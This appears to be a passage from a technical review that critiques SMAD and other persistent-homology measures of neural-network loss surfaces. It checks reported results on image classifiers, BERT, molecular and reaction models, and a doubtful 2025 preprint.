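In the ten-point example, R is 2.0. The heights are 0.8 for A, 0.1 for C and 0.3 for B. B's height is less than its lifetime of 0.5 because its branch first meets another at 0.7. If each point belongs to the minimum it leads down to, the basins of A, C and B contain 4, 1 and 5 points, and SMAD is (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.5)/3 = 0.08.

A low SMAD can mean either shallow basins or many of them, although Chen and colleagues interpret a lower SMAD as a smoother surface. Removing the dip at C, for example, makes the surface smoother but raises SMAD from 0.08 to 0.155. This happens because each point belongs to only one basin, so the shares *w*ᵢ/N add up to at most 1 and SMAD can't exceed 1/|S|. A surface with 100 minima scores at most 0.01, however rough it is.

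### What SMAD detected in image classifiers

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues report a SMAD of 0.00015 ± 0.00007 with skip connections and 0.0057 ± 0.0098 without, a 40-fold difference. Earlier work had found that skip connections smooth the loss surface, so Chen and colleagues treat this result as a check that SMAD works. However, the spread without skip connections is larger than the mean, and SMAD can't be negative, so one or a few seeds must have produced most of that mean. With four seeds, for example, three values of 0.0008 and one of 0.0204 would give exactly these figures, and the typical difference would be about 5-fold.

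They also trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to underfit, fit well and overfit.

| | Underfit | Well-fit | Overfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Epochs | 5 | up to 80 | 200 |
| Dropout | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Weight decay | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Altered copies of images | no | yes | no |
| Test accuracy | 48.9% | 87.9% | 55.3% |
| Gap (points) | 5.9 | 10.7 | 44.7 |
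| SMAD | 0.234 | 0.130 | 0.294 |

SMAD does not rank the three networks by generalisation gap or by test accuracy. The best network has the lowest SMAD, and the overfit network, which has the widest gap, has the highest. The underfit network has the middle SMAD, although it has the smallest gap and the lowest test accuracy.

The experiment also can't show what caused the differences in SMAD, since the networks differ in all five settings in the table and the underfit one was also trained with a larger batch size. Ranking the three networks by number of training examples, a known confounder, gives the same order as ranking them by SMAD. A SMAD of 0.294 is possible only if the surface has at most three minima, while 0.130 is possible with up to seven. Chen and colleagues interpret the overfit network's score as roughness, but it can't come from a large number of small basins.

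SMAD and curvature can move in opposite directions during training. Chen and colleagues studied copies of the language model BERT at several points in training. In one copy, between steps 20,000 and 40,000, the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues, a measure of total curvature) rose from 534 to 5,413, while SMAD fell from 0.107 to 0.065. They conclude that the model had moved into a steeper but simpler basin.

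SMAD could also have fallen because steeper walls increased R, without any change in the barriers. The largest eigenvalue rose from 5.5 to 24.1 over the same period. If the loss followed this curvature to the edge of the grid, at a distance of 0.5, it would rise by 0.7 at the earlier step and 3.0 at the later one. Barriers of the same height would then be about a quarter as large relative to R.

### Molecules and chemical reactions

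On molecular data, SMAD did not predict performance. Chen and colleagues compared two graph neural networks, SchNet and DimeNet++, on ten properties of small molecules. For each property, they calculated the difference between the networks in error, trace and SMAD. The differences in error had a Spearman correlation of −0.77 with the differences in trace, but no significant correlation with the differences in SMAD.

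They conclude that a smaller trace goes with higher accuracy, but their own values suggest the opposite. Subtracting DimeNet++'s trace and error from SchNet's reproduces the −0.77, so SchNet did relatively better where its trace was relatively larger. For the dipole moment, for example, SchNet had a trace of 281 against 8 for DimeNet++, but an error of 0.02 against 0.03. The properties have different units, but using the ratio of the errors instead of their difference still gives −0.65. Half of the 20 traces are negative, which is impossible at a minimum, so many of these networks had probably not reached one.

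The most favourable result for SMAD comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared six versions of a graph neural network that predicts which product a catalyst favours in a chemical reaction. They computed SMAD from reactions in the published literature and measured the error on new experiments, which served as out-of-distribution data.

| Version | Error on literature reactions | Error on new experiments | SMAD × 10,000 |
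|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold augmentation | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| Charge features | 0.64 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Topological features from a quantum-chemistry program | 0.65 | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| No augmentation | 0.80 | 0.57 | 6.8 |
| 100-fold augmentation | 0.67 | 0.56 | 7.2 |
| 20-fold augmentation | 0.67 | 0.59 | 22 |

SMAD has a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the error on new experiments. The error on literature reactions, which requires no topology, has a correlation of 0.90. SMAD's advantage is therefore tiny, and the comparison includes only six networks.

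Chen and colleagues also tested whether adding SMAD improves predictions based on literature error alone. They left out one network at a time and used the other five to predict its error on new experiments. Adding SMAD reduced the average prediction error from 0.135 to 0.020. But guessing the average error of the other five networks gives about 0.041, so using literature error alone is worse than ignoring it. Nearly all of the 0.135 comes from the network without augmentation, whose literature error of 0.80 is far outside the range of the others. A fairer comparison is 0.041 against 0.020, which still favours SMAD.

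The loss surfaces in this experiment came from the literature test set, not the training data, so this use of SMAD still requires held-out examples. The experiment also tests performance on new data rather than the generalisation gap, since all six networks did better on the new experiments than on the literature test set.

### A preprint with the opposite sign

*Categorical Invariants of Learning Dynamics* (2025) reports that networks with more persistence have smaller generalisation gaps. The experiment used 50 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with various learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay values and augmentation settings. For each one, the preprint describes sampling 5,000 weight settings within a distance of 1 and adding up all the lifetimes. The fitted line is

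gap = 0.12 − 0.034 × total persistence

with an R² of 0.82. This would be one of the strongest results for any topological measure, but there are good reasons to doubt it.

The line predicts a gap of −1.58 at a total persistence of 50, but the preprint reports a gap of 0.01 for networks above 50. More seriously, the printed code computes the loss at every sampled weight setting but never uses these losses in the filtration. Instead, it builds a Vietoris–Rips filtration from the distances between the random changes to the weights. These distances do not depend on the trained network, so all 50 networks should have almost the same persistence. Random points in a space with millions of dimensions are also nearly all far apart. Even within a ball of radius 1, the H0 lifetimes of 5,000 such points would add up to about 7,000, yet the preprint reports totals below 20 for some networks. Either the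 experiment used different code or the figures are wrong.

The preprint reports that larger batches went with higher persistence and better generalisation, but it does not show how well batch size or augmentation alone predicts the generalisation gap.

A lifetime measures the height of a barrier, not the width of a basin, which weakens the preprint's explanation that long lifetimes indicate flat minima. Listing each of the example's ten losses twice in a row doubles the width of every basin but leaves the diagram unchanged. A deep, narrow basin can therefore have a longer lifetime than a wide, shallow one.

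Even so, both signs could be correct under different definitions of the measure. If the measure includes the depth of the basin that contains the trained network, a longer lifetime means that the network is harder to dislodge from a good solution. If it covers only the barriers around other, worse minima, longer lifetimes mean more obstacles to reaching a good solution. Total lifetime grows with the number of basins, while average lifetime often shrinks. SMAD also depends on the size of the basins and the range of the losses. A claim that persistence predicts generalisation therefore needs to specify which basins it counts, how it combines their lifetimes and how it treats the component that never dies.

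Theory has not settled whether more persistence goes with better or worse generalisation either. *Emergent Low-Dimensional Topological Dynamics Dictate Generalization and Escape Mechanics* (Cao, 2026) derives an upper bound on the generalisation gap that grows with the longest lifetime in each diagram, which suggests that less persistence is better. But the gap itself need not grow with the bound, and Cao notes that nobody can compute these lifetimes for networks with billions of weights.

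### A few directions out of millions

A slice through the loss surface can show barriers that don't exist in the full space. Take the loss (*x*² + *y*² − 1)², which is 0 everywhere on a circle of radius 1. Along the *x*-axis it has two minima, at −1 and 1, with a barrier of height 1 at *x* = 0. The slice's H0 persistence diagram therefore has a point at (0, 1). In the full plane, a path around the circle connects the two minima without any rise in loss.

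Adding directions can lower the barrier between two given networks but never raise it, because it adds paths. Chen and colleagues saw this in their chemical networks, where basins that looked separate in three dimensions were part of a single valley in five. But extra directions can add new minima. Geniesse and colleagues found many more minima and saddles in four dimensions than in three, although the overall shape was similar. The number of saddles, the average persistence and SMAD can therefore depend on how many directions the researcher chose, and a barrier that remains in five dimensions might disappear in six.

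The grid also has to be fine enough to estimate birth and death values accurately. Barannikov and colleagues prove that the error in each value is at most the largest distance from any point to the nearest grid point, multiplied by the loss's maximum rate of change. Halving that distance takes 4 times as many grid points in two dimensions and 32 times as many in five.

The directions also differ between networks, because each network has its own Hessian. Two runs with the same architecture and training data have the same full loss surface, whatever their learning rates or seeds, so its persistence diagram can't distinguish the trained networks. A loss-surface measure can distinguish them only by describing the region around each network, so the choice of region is part of the measure.

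### Rescaling the weights

Dinh and co-authors argued in 2017 that sharp minima can generalise well, which Barannikov and colleagues also mention. Sharpness alone is a poor guide to generalisation because the ReLU network rescaling described in the section on neural persistence can also change the curvature of the loss surface.

Suppose a network with two positive weights, *u* and *v*, multiplies its input by *uv* and should learn to return positive inputs unchanged. Its loss is (*uv* − 1)². The settings *u* = *v* = 1 and *u* = 10, *v* = 0.1 give the same network and a loss of 0, but the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. Moving a distance of 0.5 along the steepest direction raises the loss to 0.69 from the first setting and to about 25 from the second. Grids of the same size centred on the two settings would therefore show very different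 surfaces for the same function.

Rescaling the weights does not change the persistent homology of the full loss surface. Barannikov and colleagues point out that any continuous, reversible change of the weight coordinates leaves the diagram unchanged, and rescaling is such a change. Measures of curvature lack this invariance. Sampling the surface on a grid also loses it, because a grid of fixed size around the rescaled network covers a different region from the rescaled version of the original grid. That region may contain different minima, and its range of losses also changes R in SMAD.

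Researchers can reduce the problem by adjusting the size of the grid. Geniesse and colleagues describe an earlier method that scales each direction to match the size of the weights in each filter. In one of their own experiments, on image segmentation, they scaled the directions layer by layer. Chen and colleagues' software can set the range along each eigenvector in proportion to 1/√λ. In the two-weight example, this would raise the loss to 0.69 at one setting and 0.50 at the other, a much smaller difference. However, Chen and colleagues used the same range in every direction for the experiments described here, so their SMAD values may partly reflect the scale of the weights. Rescaling a trained network without changing its predictions and then recomputing SMAD would show how large this effect is.
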